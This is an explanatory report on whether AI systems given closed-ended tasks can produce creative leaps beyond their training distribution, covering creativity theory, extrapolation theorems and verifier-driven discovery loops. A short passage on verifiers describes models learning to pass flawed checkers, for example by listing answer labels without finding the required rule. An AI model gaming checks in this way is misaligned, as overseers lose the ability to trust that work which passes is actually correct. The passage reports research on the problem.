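# Can AI systems confined to closed-ended tasks make creative leaps beyond their training distribution?

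## What counts as a closed-ended task, a training distribution and a creative leap

Most AI systems learn from a fixed body of examples. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can come up with an idea that is new in kind, or only with variations on those examples. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed a test in February 2026. He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives by itself at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The training data would include Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory leaves unexplained, but not the explanation of gravity as a curvature of space and time, which nobody had yet worked out.

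AI systems can now solve problems that had defeated people. In November 2026 they helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, though according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The Riemann hypothesis had already been stated, however, whereas in 1911 nobody had yet formulated general relativity. The dispute is about whether a system that works towards a goal set by someone else, with a test for success, can reach an idea that its training data do not contain, and what it would need to do so.

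### Examples, rewards and verifiers

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. For a language model the examples are texts, and the job is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a probability distribution over texts. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write it as a product in which each token has a probability that depends on the tokens before it:

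p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The program writes text by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. A *base model* is a model trained only to predict text.

We can also think of the training examples as draws from a probability distribution, called the *training distribution*. In the 1911 library, worked problems in Newtonian mechanics are common, while pages on curved spacetime are extremely rare or absent. Inputs or outputs that are extremely rare or absent in the training distribution are *out-of-distribution*.

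The *support* of the model's own distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. An ordinary language model gives nearly every token some probability at every step, so its support includes almost any text, even Einstein's field equations, and is of little interest. The *effective support* is more useful in practice. It is the set of outputs one can expect within a realistic number of attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a quantity called *pass@k*. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is about 63%. But if a derivation requires exactly the right 100 tokens, and the model gives the right token a probability of one half at each step, a single attempt succeeds with a probability of about one in 10³⁰,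 too low for any computer to ever make enough attempts.

Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities after the first stage of training. The model tries things and a reward strengthens what worked. Where the reward comes from a *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out one common version. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, the verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0, and the algorithm scores each answer by how far its reward lies from the group's average:

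A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one is right. The right one scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training shifts the weights to make the right attempt more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A verifier can reward a good idea only after the model has produced it, which is why effective support matters so much to the dispute.

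A verifier may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or pass a proof to a proof checker such as Lean, which confirms each logical step mechanically. In a game, the rules serve as the verifier. Wrong answers can still pass such checks, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts it their great advantage that they leave no learned judge for the model to fool. In one case from Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, an attacker got a repair known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from a standard programming benchmark. In another, the puzzles called for a general rule, but the checker looked only at the labels that the rule was supposed to predict. Models trained against it learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A verifier's approval therefore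 shows that an answer passed the test, but not whether a new concept lies behind it.

### Closed-ended and open-ended tasks

A *closed-ended task* is one whose goal and test of success somebody has fixed before work starts, such as winning a game of chess or proving a stated theorem. In an *open-ended task*, the worker must also decide what to aim for or what would count as success. Examples include designing a house without simply taking a standard plan, and choosing which question in physics to work on for the next ten years. Psychologists have long suspected that much of creativity lies in open-ended tasks. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* recounts how Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels studied art students and found that those who went looking for a problem did more creative work and had more success in their careers.

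A closed-ended task can leave room for a new idea. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a good reason to think so in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which lists six conditions that people had proposed for calling a problem well structured. One is a definite criterion for testing a solution, with a mechanical way of applying it. Another is that everything the solver might come to know about the problem fits into spaces of possibilities laid out beforehand. Theorem proving meets the condition about testing once a proof checker exists, but it fails the one about knowledge, because a good prover may reason about the logical system from outside or borrow the plan of a proof from another theorem. Mechanical provers in 1973 usually failed on hard theorems, and people said they lacked ingenuity. Simon replied that ingenuity generally means breaking out of the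 space one was given.

A closed-ended task specifies what counts as a solution but not how to reach it. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) describes a procedure for language models that uses this freedom. The task's requirements stay the same, while the model proposes a different set of working assumptions and searches for a solution under them.

Simon himself thought that no real boundary separates the two kinds of problem. A chess player cannot compute the best move and has to settle for a rough measure of a good position, so the player keeps redefining the problem throughout the game. That is true of the player's thinking, but the rules still determine who won. The 1911 proposal is harder to classify, because Einstein had no answer key, while an examiner who hides general relativity from a machine does. The examiner can therefore grade as a closed-ended task what was open-ended for Einstein.

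### Two senses of "narrow"

People call an AI system narrow for two different reasons, and arguments go wrong when they confuse the two. Some systems are narrow because engineers built and trained them for a single domain, such as a program that has only ever played Go. This report calls these *narrow systems*. Other systems are broadly trained but are given a closed-ended task, such as a language model trained on chemistry, law and poetry that is asked to prove one theorem.

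The answer could easily differ between a narrow system like the Go program and a language model. Bringing in a method from a distant field is one of the most common ways to make progress on a hard problem, and the Go program has no other field to draw on. But it can play itself millions of times and score every game by the rules, so it doesn't depend on records of human play. The language model has learned from writing across many fields, but it has also picked up the habits of the people who wrote it. A creative result from one kind of system, such as a language model's proof or a Go program's surprising move, is therefore weak evidence about what the other kind can do.

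Sources differ on which AI systems are narrow and which are general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to many other tasks. AlphaFold 3 is narrow if the test is whether a system was trained on a single domain.

### Three senses of "beyond the training data"

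The phrase "beyond the training data" can make a weak claim or a very strong one.

1. *Unseen*: the output is not a copy of any example.
2. *Improbable*: the training distribution makes the output very rare.
3. *Inexpressible*: the concepts in the data provide no way to state it.

Almost any twenty-word sentence is new, and a model that produced only unseen sentences could still be very dull. The serious argument is about the other two. They correspond roughly to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between "improbabilist" creativity, which joins familiar ideas in new ways, and "impossibilist" creativity, which works on the space of ideas itself. *Précis of The creative mind* (Boden, 2010) calls the second the deeper type.

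Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives the strongest sense a geometrical picture. Suppose that all the data lie along one line in a plane. To estimate a value between two data points is interpolation, and to estimate one further along the line is extrapolation. Ord's word for an estimate *off* the line, in a direction in which the data never vary, is hyperpolation. It sounds hopeless, since infinitely many surfaces pass through any one curve. But take the curve

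f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

The 400 looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), the pattern of ripples around a pebble dropped in a pond. The original curve is a slice through these ripples 20 units from the centre. The full pattern is simpler than the slice, which makes the guess reasonable. Ord connects such guesses with *abduction*, inferring a new hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, as one infers a dropped glass from shards on the floor. Unlike deduction, which draws out consequences, and induction, which generalises from many cases, abduction may start from a single odd fact. Ord suggested in 2024 that the limited creativity of AI systems is closely tied to their limited ability to hyperpolate.

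*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) proposes that this limit arises because concepts can grow only in directions where the old ones leave a patterned error. Models would therefore recombine concepts freely but rarely abstract. No measurement supports this interpretation of how models behave.

However, "inexpressible" can't be taken literally, because people can explain new concepts in old words. Otherwise nobody could teach them. A patient physicist in 1911 could have followed all of a modern textbook on general relativity. The word has to mean something weaker, perhaps that the old concepts express the idea only at great length, or give nobody a reason to put those words together. The inexpressible then begins to look like an extreme case of the improbable. Anyone who claims that a model cannot go beyond its data needs to say which sense they mean.

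### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and describes three forms of it. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity finds something unnoticed within an accepted style or set of rules. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a lane that was already on the map. *Transformational* creativity changes the style or rules themselves. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which left benzene unexplained. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string closed into a ring, and his idea opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

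The three are not listed in order of worth. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) notes that most of what great scientists and artists do is exploration. There is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. Some theorists argue that transformation is just exploration one level up, a search through possible rules. Boden disagrees, because exploration leaves the rules of the space unchanged. The suggestion matters for AI because if rules form a space, a program can search it. Boden had already described programs that altered their own rules at random and bred from the best results. Changing the rules was relatively easy, but it was hard to state what is valuable clearly enough for a program to judge the results, so the programs lacked a verifier.

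One part of the scheme is out of date. In 2009 Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest kind for computers because they lacked a person's rich store of knowledge. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 language models and 75 people on finding links, analogies and blends between unrelated things, and nearly every model scored higher than the people. The models did worst at blends, where they had to find an abstraction that both things share.

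Boden also separates psychological creativity, which produces ideas new to their maker, from historical creativity, which produces ideas new to history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a frayed sleeve shows psychological creativity, although Shakespeare had the idea first. If he borrowed the image from nobody, his creativity was historical as well. A machine that rediscovered general relativity from a 1911 library would show only psychological creativity, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was historically creative because it was new to everyone.

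### What makes a result a leap

A *creative leap* can be defined as a valuable result that is new to the world and needs a concept, method or premise nobody had applied to the problem. Transformational cases such as Kekulé's ring are the strongest examples. A longer calculation by a known method does not qualify, however useful.

The main objection to any such definition is that human discoveries are also built from older parts, so disqualifying machines for using them would disqualify nearly everyone. Einstein called "combinatory play" the essential feature of productive thought, and closed curves were already familiar when Kekulé drew benzene as a ring.

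In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, regards the result as a real conceptual advance. He thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions rather than relying on brute search. But it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which he contrasts with Einstein's kind of discovery. Under the definition above, what matters is whether anyone had already applied those ideas to this problem, not how old they are. That seems the fairer standard, since it is the one people meet. However, only someone who knows the literature well can apply it, and almost any step looks small in hindsight.

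There are three main answers to this question. The first is no. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models can generalise and increasingly deduce, but lack any mechanism for the abduction that supplies new premises. Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly argue that AI agents are capable of combination and exploration but not transformation. The second answer is yes, given enough search and a verifier to recognise success. The third is yes, but only if the system also chooses its own problems. Hassabis leans this way, saying in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* that solving a conjecture is not enough and that AI needs to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

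## What mathematical theory says about producing what the training data lack

Sceptics often say that a neural network can only recombine its inputs. Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, expresses this claim in terms of linear algebra, where the span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling and adding them. Two arrows that lie flat on a table and point in different directions span the tabletop, but no combination of them rises above it. By analogy, Heninger takes the span of ideas to be every thought anyone has ever had, together with all recombinations of those thoughts and their parts. He argues that people must sometimes add ideas from outside this span, since there were once no thoughts, but that neural networks never do, because each layer only combines the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple function. He would be surprised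 if, by 2050, a model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism, or if one trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry.

The argument relies on the fact that combining linear combinations of vectors gives only more linear combinations of the same vectors. A network's layers lack this property. Scaling a single number x and adding constants gives only straight lines, but networks commonly also apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying this function to x and to −x and adding the results gives |x|, whose graph has a corner, and no sum of straight lines has a corner. With enough units, a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. Training may fail to find the right weights, but the layered structure does not by itself confine a network to the span of its inputs.

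Whether an idea lies within the span of the training data also depends on which parts one counts, such as words or ideas. Ord points out that one could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond any idea in it. Heninger accepts this and discusses an example from chess. Strong programs advanced the pawn at the right-hand edge of the board more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters later learned the strategy from them. He thinks the programs found it by searching through sequences of moves, so they recombined moves rather than inventing a strategy. He grants that his limit would hardly matter if one could always search a larger set like this, but he thinks some sets are too large to search and others too hard to identify.

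His best evidence is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 1977 Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children, most of whom had only a few hundred gestures they used at home. The school had 40 pupils that year and 400 by 1983. When an American linguist visited in 1986, she found that they had invented a language with its own grammar. A few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under a decade by trying out gestures at random. This is a strong point about how efficiently people search, but it does not identify anything that machines could not find.

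### Inside and outside the data

A related claim is that networks only interpolate. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make this claim part of a proposed limit on language models in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They propose that a model cannot do a task that requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the data's correlations do not encode, or information newer than the data. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

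On paper, most new dots fall inside the band. This changes completely in high dimensions, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show with a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. Draw N points at random from a ball in d dimensions, then draw one more. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above the following threshold, and to 0 if N is below it:

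2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if photographs were spread out like points in a ball, the threshold would be around 10⁴⁵⁹.

This happens because the volume of a high-dimensional object concentrates near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner 95% of the radius contains only about 0.6% of the volume (0.95¹⁰⁰). Nearly every point is therefore close to the surface and extreme in some direction.

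Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to describe each image with 512 numbers, then kept a random subset of those numbers. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, zero for small photographs and 1% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Networks classify images outside the hull well, so they do not work only by interpolation in this geometric sense.

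The hull is therefore a poor limit on what a model can produce, since an ordinary new photograph lies outside it. The experiment by Kimuya and colleagues does not show otherwise. They had a language model write scripts to generate measurements of a short circuit with diodes, and compared the output with readings from a real one. The generated figures fitted Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, whereas the real readings scattered by about six thousandths of an ohm. Even with the full procedure in its prompt, the model put all its data in the wrong voltage range. The model did fail to imitate an instrument, but by their own account the task meets all three of their conditions, so the result cannot show that the hull caused the failure.

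The hull theorem is not evidence of creative leaps either. The test images outside the hull were ordinary ones, such as another seven or another cat, and came from the same source as the training images, so they were not out-of-distribution. An image outside the hull can also still be within the span of the training images. Ord distinguishes the convex hull from the larger *affine hull*, which allows negative weights and so extends without limit in every direction in which the data vary. A set of 50,000 small photographs varies in practically all of its 3,072 directions. Weighted sums of their pixel values can therefore produce any picture of that size, including a thumbnail of the first cubist painting.

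Whether a test case lies outside the hull of the training data can also depend on the coordinates used. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) took networks whose last inner layer had 128 units and trained a second network to compress that layer's activity. Between four and eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and in this smaller space most test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The two findings are compatible. Points along a bent wire lie between its ends if you measure along the wire, but off the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership did. The study used small networks and two image collections, so the results may not carry over to large language models. They do suggest that much of the difficulty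 in handling a new case is finding coordinates that place it near familiar ones, which is also a fair description of some scientific discoveries.

Prediction far outside the data is possible given enough information about the structure of what is being learned. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves this for a class of functions of infinitely many variables, given assumptions about how strongly the function depends on each variable. Under these assumptions, the error outside the sampled region still shrinks at a steady rate as the approximation becomes more detailed. Stable extrapolation also sacrifices less learning speed with infinitely many variables than with one. With a single variable, it means giving up the exponentially fast learning that is possible inside the data, whereas with infinitely many, learning inside the data is already slower. The assumptions make this extrapolation possible,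 as a preference for simplicity did in Ord's example of the ripples.

### New strings from old examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) prove a more encouraging result in *Language Generation in the Limit*, which studies a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list that the algorithm can consult, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm has to produce a string in the language that the adversary has not yet shown. It gets no feedback on its answers. For any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even an infinite one, there is an algorithm that makes only finitely many mistakes and then produces new valid strings forever.

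This is surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no algorithm can, in general, identify a language from example strings alone. Suppose there are two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. After a thousand strings of even length, the algorithm still cannot determine which is correct. But any unseen string of even length is valid in both, so the algorithm can produce new valid strings without identifying the language.

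The algorithm sacrifices breadth for this safety, because it may end up generating from ever sparser parts of the language. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) cites a later theorem by Kleinberg and Wei that no algorithm can guarantee covering more than half of the language if it may not repeat strings the adversary has shown, since the adversary can always reveal some strings first.

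The guarantee also requires the true language to be on the list from the start. If the list held only Newtonian theories, the guarantee would not extend to curved spacetime. The theorem shows that a system can reliably produce outputs missing from its training data, but those outputs still follow rules that somebody has already listed.

### Generate, verify, accumulate, retrain

The algorithm in that game gets no feedback. A system with a verifier does, and Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, give a mathematical model of what such a system can discover. They imagine a space of candidates, such as all possible proofs, of which some are valid. The system repeats four steps:

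1. *Generate*: the model draws a batch of candidates from its current probability distribution, Q.
2. *Verify*: a verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. *Accumulate*: the accepted candidates join an archive.
4. *Retrain*: training on the archive changes Q, and the next round begins.

If the number of valid results is finite and the archive starts without errors, four conditions together ensure that the system eventually finds every valid result with probability 1.

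- *Retention*: the system never loses a valid result that it has found.
- *Persistent exposure*: for as long as a valid result remains undiscovered, its chances of appearing in successive rounds add up to infinity.
- *Acceptance*: whenever a valid result appears, the verifier accepts it with at least some fixed probability above zero.
- *No false positives*: the verifier never accepts an invalid candidate.

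Persistent exposure is the least obvious of these. Suppose the system makes one attempt per round, and a certain proof has a chance of 1/2 of appearing in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The probability of missing it for n rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1) and approaches zero, so the system will eventually find the proof, though perhaps very late. But if the chance halves each round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), the system has a 29% probability of never finding the proof, however long it runs.

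The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they put no limit on how long success might take. They are useful mainly because each corresponds to a way to fail: forgetting, exploring too little, rejecting good ideas, and filling the archive with errors.

The model also has an *exploration barrier*. If retraining never widens the support of Q, the system can never find a valid result that lay outside the support at the start, because every later support is contained in the first. This is the precise version of the claim that a system cannot go beyond its training. But a language model's literal support excludes almost nothing, so Avestimehr and colleagues say that the effective support matters instead. Whether reinforcement learning widens the effective support of real models is an empirical question.

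### Lock-in and anchoring

Retraining can also narrow the search. In the simplest version of the model, each round multiplies a candidate's probability by a factor that depends on its score s, where η sets the strength of the reward:

new Q(x) ∝ Q(x) · e^(η·s(x))

Candidates that resemble something in the archive score higher. Suppose that an accepted proof and an undiscovered one start out equally likely, and that each round of retraining doubles the odds in favour of the accepted one. After 20 rounds the odds are about a million to one. The chance of finding the undiscovered proof shrinks so quickly from round to round that the chances add up to a finite sum, as in the example of the halving chances, so the system may never find it. Avestimehr and colleagues call this lock-in, and it can happen even when the missing proof was well within reach at the beginning.

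The remedy is an anchor. Each round pulls the distribution part of the way back towards a fixed base distribution B, which might come from the original model or from replaying the original data:

new Q(x) ∝ Q(x)^ρ · B(x)^(1−ρ) · e^(γ·s(x))

Here ρ lies between 0 and 1, and γ is the strength of the reward after allowing for the anchor. Each round now multiplies a candidate's accumulated advantage by ρ before adding the new reward. If ρ is one half and each round adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds, the total advantage never exceeds 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the odds between two candidates never change from their original value by more than a factor of e², about 7.4. Every candidate in the base keeps a minimum chance of appearing, which secures persistent exposure. But an anchor only preserves what the base already contains, because if B(x) is zero, the formula gives zero in every later round.

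Some reinforcement learning methods penalise a model for drifting from its base model, and the penalty acts as an anchor of this kind. A strong anchor can both help and hinder creative leaps, because it stops training from eliminating unlikely ideas but also from making them much more likely.

### The cost of further discoveries

Avestimehr and colleagues also estimate how the cost of discovery grows. Rank the valid results from the most to the least likely, and assume that the probability of the j-th is proportional to 1/j^α, with α greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a pattern, known as Zipf's law. After S valid attempts, the system has probably seen every result whose probability is above about 1/S, which means those down to a rank of about S^(1/α). Turning this around, D different discoveries cost a number of attempts of order

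D^α

With α = 2, making ten times as many discoveries takes a hundred times as many attempts, because the system keeps finding the same easy results. With α = 1.2, it takes about sixteen times as many attempts. If computing power doubles every year and α is 2, the number of discoveries doubles only every two years.

The law holds only if the probabilities follow this pattern and a steady share of the attempts is valid. Nobody has measured α for mathematical research. Avestimehr and colleagues list only illustrative values, from about 2 for elementary mathematics down to about 1.05 for open problems. Even with a low α, open problems could take a lot of effort, because α describes how quickly the required effort rises, not how high it starts. The law also counts every discovery equally, whether it is a dull lemma or the general theory of relativity.

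### How reliable the verifier must be

Rare discoveries also demand a very good verifier. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is valid and new, that half of all candidates are invalid, and that the rest repeat known results. Suppose further that the verifier accepts every valid candidate, and that we can tolerate errors in 10% of the new entries to the archive. The highest acceptable false-positive rate, δ, is

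δ = r · M · f / (U · (1 − f)) = (1 × 0.0001 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.000022

where r is the share of valid candidates that the verifier accepts, M the probability of a new valid candidate, f the tolerated share of errors and U the probability of an invalid candidate. That is about 2 in 100,000. To see why it must be so low, consider a million candidates. They include 100 new valid results and 500,000 invalid ones. At the permitted rate about 11 invalid ones get through, which makes 11 errors among 111 new entries. A verifier that wrongly accepted one invalid candidate in a thousand would let in 500, and five out of six new entries would be wrong.

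The requirement also becomes stricter as the system uses up the easy discoveries. When only one candidate in a million is valid and new, the tolerable rate falls to about 2 in 10 million. Retraining worsens the problem because an error in the archive can make similar errors more likely in the next round.

A proof checker avoids the problem, at least for the formal statement it checks, which gives mathematics a large advantage. Gupta and Joshi's survey showed that software tests are far less reliable. Training against them rewards any code that passes, even if it is wrong.

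### A twenty-step argument

How far a system can get depends heavily on when the verifier checks its work. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps in a row, and the model finds the right step one time in ten. If the verifier checks only complete proofs, a blind search needs about 10²⁰ attempts, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second. If the verifier checks each step before the model goes on, each step takes about ten tries and the whole proof about 200.

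| The verifier checks after | Tries needed, on average |
|---|---|
| all 20 steps | 10²⁰ |
| every 5 steps | 400,000 |
| every 2 steps | 1,000 |
| every step | 200 |

The model and the proof are the same in every row, but the proof lies outside the model's effective support in the first row and well inside it in the others.

However, the verifier in the last row has to recognise that a step leads towards the goal. A proof checker confirms only that a step is logically correct, and at any point in a proof there are countless correct steps that bring it no closer to the goal. A person or another system must still judge which partial results are promising. A trained model may be able to do this for a proof in a familiar style. It is harder for an argument that depends on a new concept, because the early steps may look pointless until the concept proves useful.

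For language models, then, the barrier to producing what the training data lack is the amount of search required. A sceptic who argues that a model cannot invent hyperbolic geometry must explain why the probability stays too low for any realistic search to succeed, even with training and intermediate checks. The span argument does not explain why the probability would stay that low.

### What widens the support

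Raising the sampling temperature flattens the model's probabilities, which makes rare outputs more common. If one token is 90 times as likely as another, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the ratio to about 9.5. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, attributes much of the blandness of chatbots to such sampling settings, which companies choose, rather than to the distribution the model learned. A higher temperature also produces more nonsense, so it helps mainly when a verifier can easily discard the nonsense. Lin therefore attributes the novelty of several well-known systems to search guided by an evaluator, rather than to the model alone.

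*Composition* can help much more. Suppose the first ten steps of the 20-step proof form a lemma. Finding the lemma by blind search takes about 10¹⁰ attempts. If the system then stores the lemma and can use it as a single step, with the same one-in-ten chance of choosing it correctly, the proof becomes 11 steps long and takes about 10¹¹ more attempts to find. The total is about a billion times smaller than 10²⁰. But the system has to recognise that the lemma is worth keeping before it knows the full proof.

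*Mutation* is how evolution reaches new forms. Ord asks how evolution could produce eyes and wings when all life three billion years ago was single-celled. DNA is a text in four letters, and random changes to it can specify an organism unlike any that exists. Organisms that survive in their environment become the starting point for further changes. Each change can be small, and no foresight is needed. A program that alters pieces of text or code and tests the results can work in the same way. However, evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success does not show that the method works with few trials.

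*New observations* add information that no amount of sampling can supply. A model may give a hypothesis a tiny probability until it receives a measurement that the hypothesis explains. Heninger counts the current input as part of what a network can recombine. So even on his account, a system connected to a telescope or a laboratory can go beyond the span of its training data.

*Human input* can help in several of these ways at once. Avestimehr and colleagues split its benefit into factors that multiply. If an expert's hints make new valid candidates ten times as common, and the expert's checking doubles the share of them that the system accepts, discoveries come 20 times as fast, not counting the expert's own proposals. They also prove that human guidance can break the exploration barrier by giving some probability to results that previously had none. This is true almost by definition, and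 it doesn't explain how the human thought of those results.

### Concepts learned along the way

Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture conceptual reframing, new measurements or causal experiments. The most serious omission is conceptual reframing, because the model fixes the set of possible candidates before the search begins and treats discoveries as separate items to collect. An accepted result may raise the probability of similar ones, but the model does not explain how a system would come to see that two very different problems are alike.

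Yet a new concept can improve the odds of finding proofs throughout a field. Suppose that, in the 20-step proof, a better way of describing the problem raises the chance of finding each step from one in ten to one in five. This modest gain per step cuts the number of blind attempts from 10²⁰ to about 10¹⁴, a factor of a million. The same reduction would apply to every other proof of that length in which the concept helps as much. The theorems set no limit on such gains, but they give no reason to expect them from a system that trains on its own accepted results.

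## The argument from general relativity that new premises cannot be learned from data

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that new concepts in physics come from a kind of inference that language models cannot perform. His January 2026 paper uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity as a test case. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have learned his starting assumptions from data, because little in the data required them, and could not have deduced them, because deduction has to start from assumptions.

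### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy takes his classification of inferences from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Each kind of inference starts with two of three items (a rule, a case and a result) and supplies the third. Peirce illustrated this with a bag of beans.

- *Deduction*: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag, so these beans are white.
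- *Induction*: these beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in this bag are white.
- *Abduction*: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans on the table are white, so they came from this bag.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction is risky, since the white beans could have come from somewhere else, but it can reach a cause that nobody has observed. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction, which is much harder than the task in the example, where the rule about the bag was already known.

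Einstein drew a similar picture in a letter to Maurice Solovine. A curved line represents the leap from sense experience to a set of axioms. One then deduces theorems from the axioms and compares them with experience. Zahavy identifies the leap with abduction.

### How Einstein found the theory

Newton's theory of gravity had one known failure when Einstein began to look beyond it in 1907. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun drifts slowly, and in 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is about 43 seconds of arc per century. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the excess is less than one ten-millionth of the angle it covers. Astronomers attributed the excess to an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess because Le Verrier had already explained irregularities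 in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, Neptune, which observers then found.

Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, not trying to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. His 1905 theory covered only observers moving at constant velocity, and he wanted to extend it to accelerating ones. He realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and that anything the person lets go of floats alongside. Conversely, a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects hit the floor, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that no experiment in a small sealed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. This is the *equivalence principle*. It has consequences that nobody had measured at the time. When a beam of light crosses the accelerating lift, the floor rises during the crossing, so the beam appears to curve downwards.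 Gravity must therefore bend light too.

In 1912 Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help with the geometry of curved spaces. They came close to the right equations but wrongly concluded that these did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. They published a worse theory in 1913, and Einstein struggled with it for two years. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks, the last of which contained the final equations:

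Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = −κ Tᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it.

Zahavy regards the work of 1913 to 1915 as mostly deduction, a long search for equations that satisfied fixed requirements. He thinks a language model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly have done it, and might even have found the mistake about weak gravity sooner by dropping one assumption at a time. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support this view. He doubts that a model could have come up with Einstein's idea of 1907.

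### Why Zahavy thinks a language model would fail

A model that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce in 1907. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have had another source of ideas, and identifies it as bodily imagination. Einstein imagined falling and noticed that acceleration feels the same as gravity. Zahavy calls this *manipulative abduction*, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming hypotheses by acting on a model of a situation. A language model is trained on text about falling but has no experience of it. The paper's listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, keeps the strong claim that such a model is "structurally incapable" of the leap.

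Zahavy's remedy is a *world model*, a system that has learned to simulate how an environment changes. It must let an agent intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable to see what happens. Generating realistic video is not enough, since the system may show an apple falling only because apples in its training videos usually fall. Zahavy considers Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates environments in which a user can act, an early step towards such a model.

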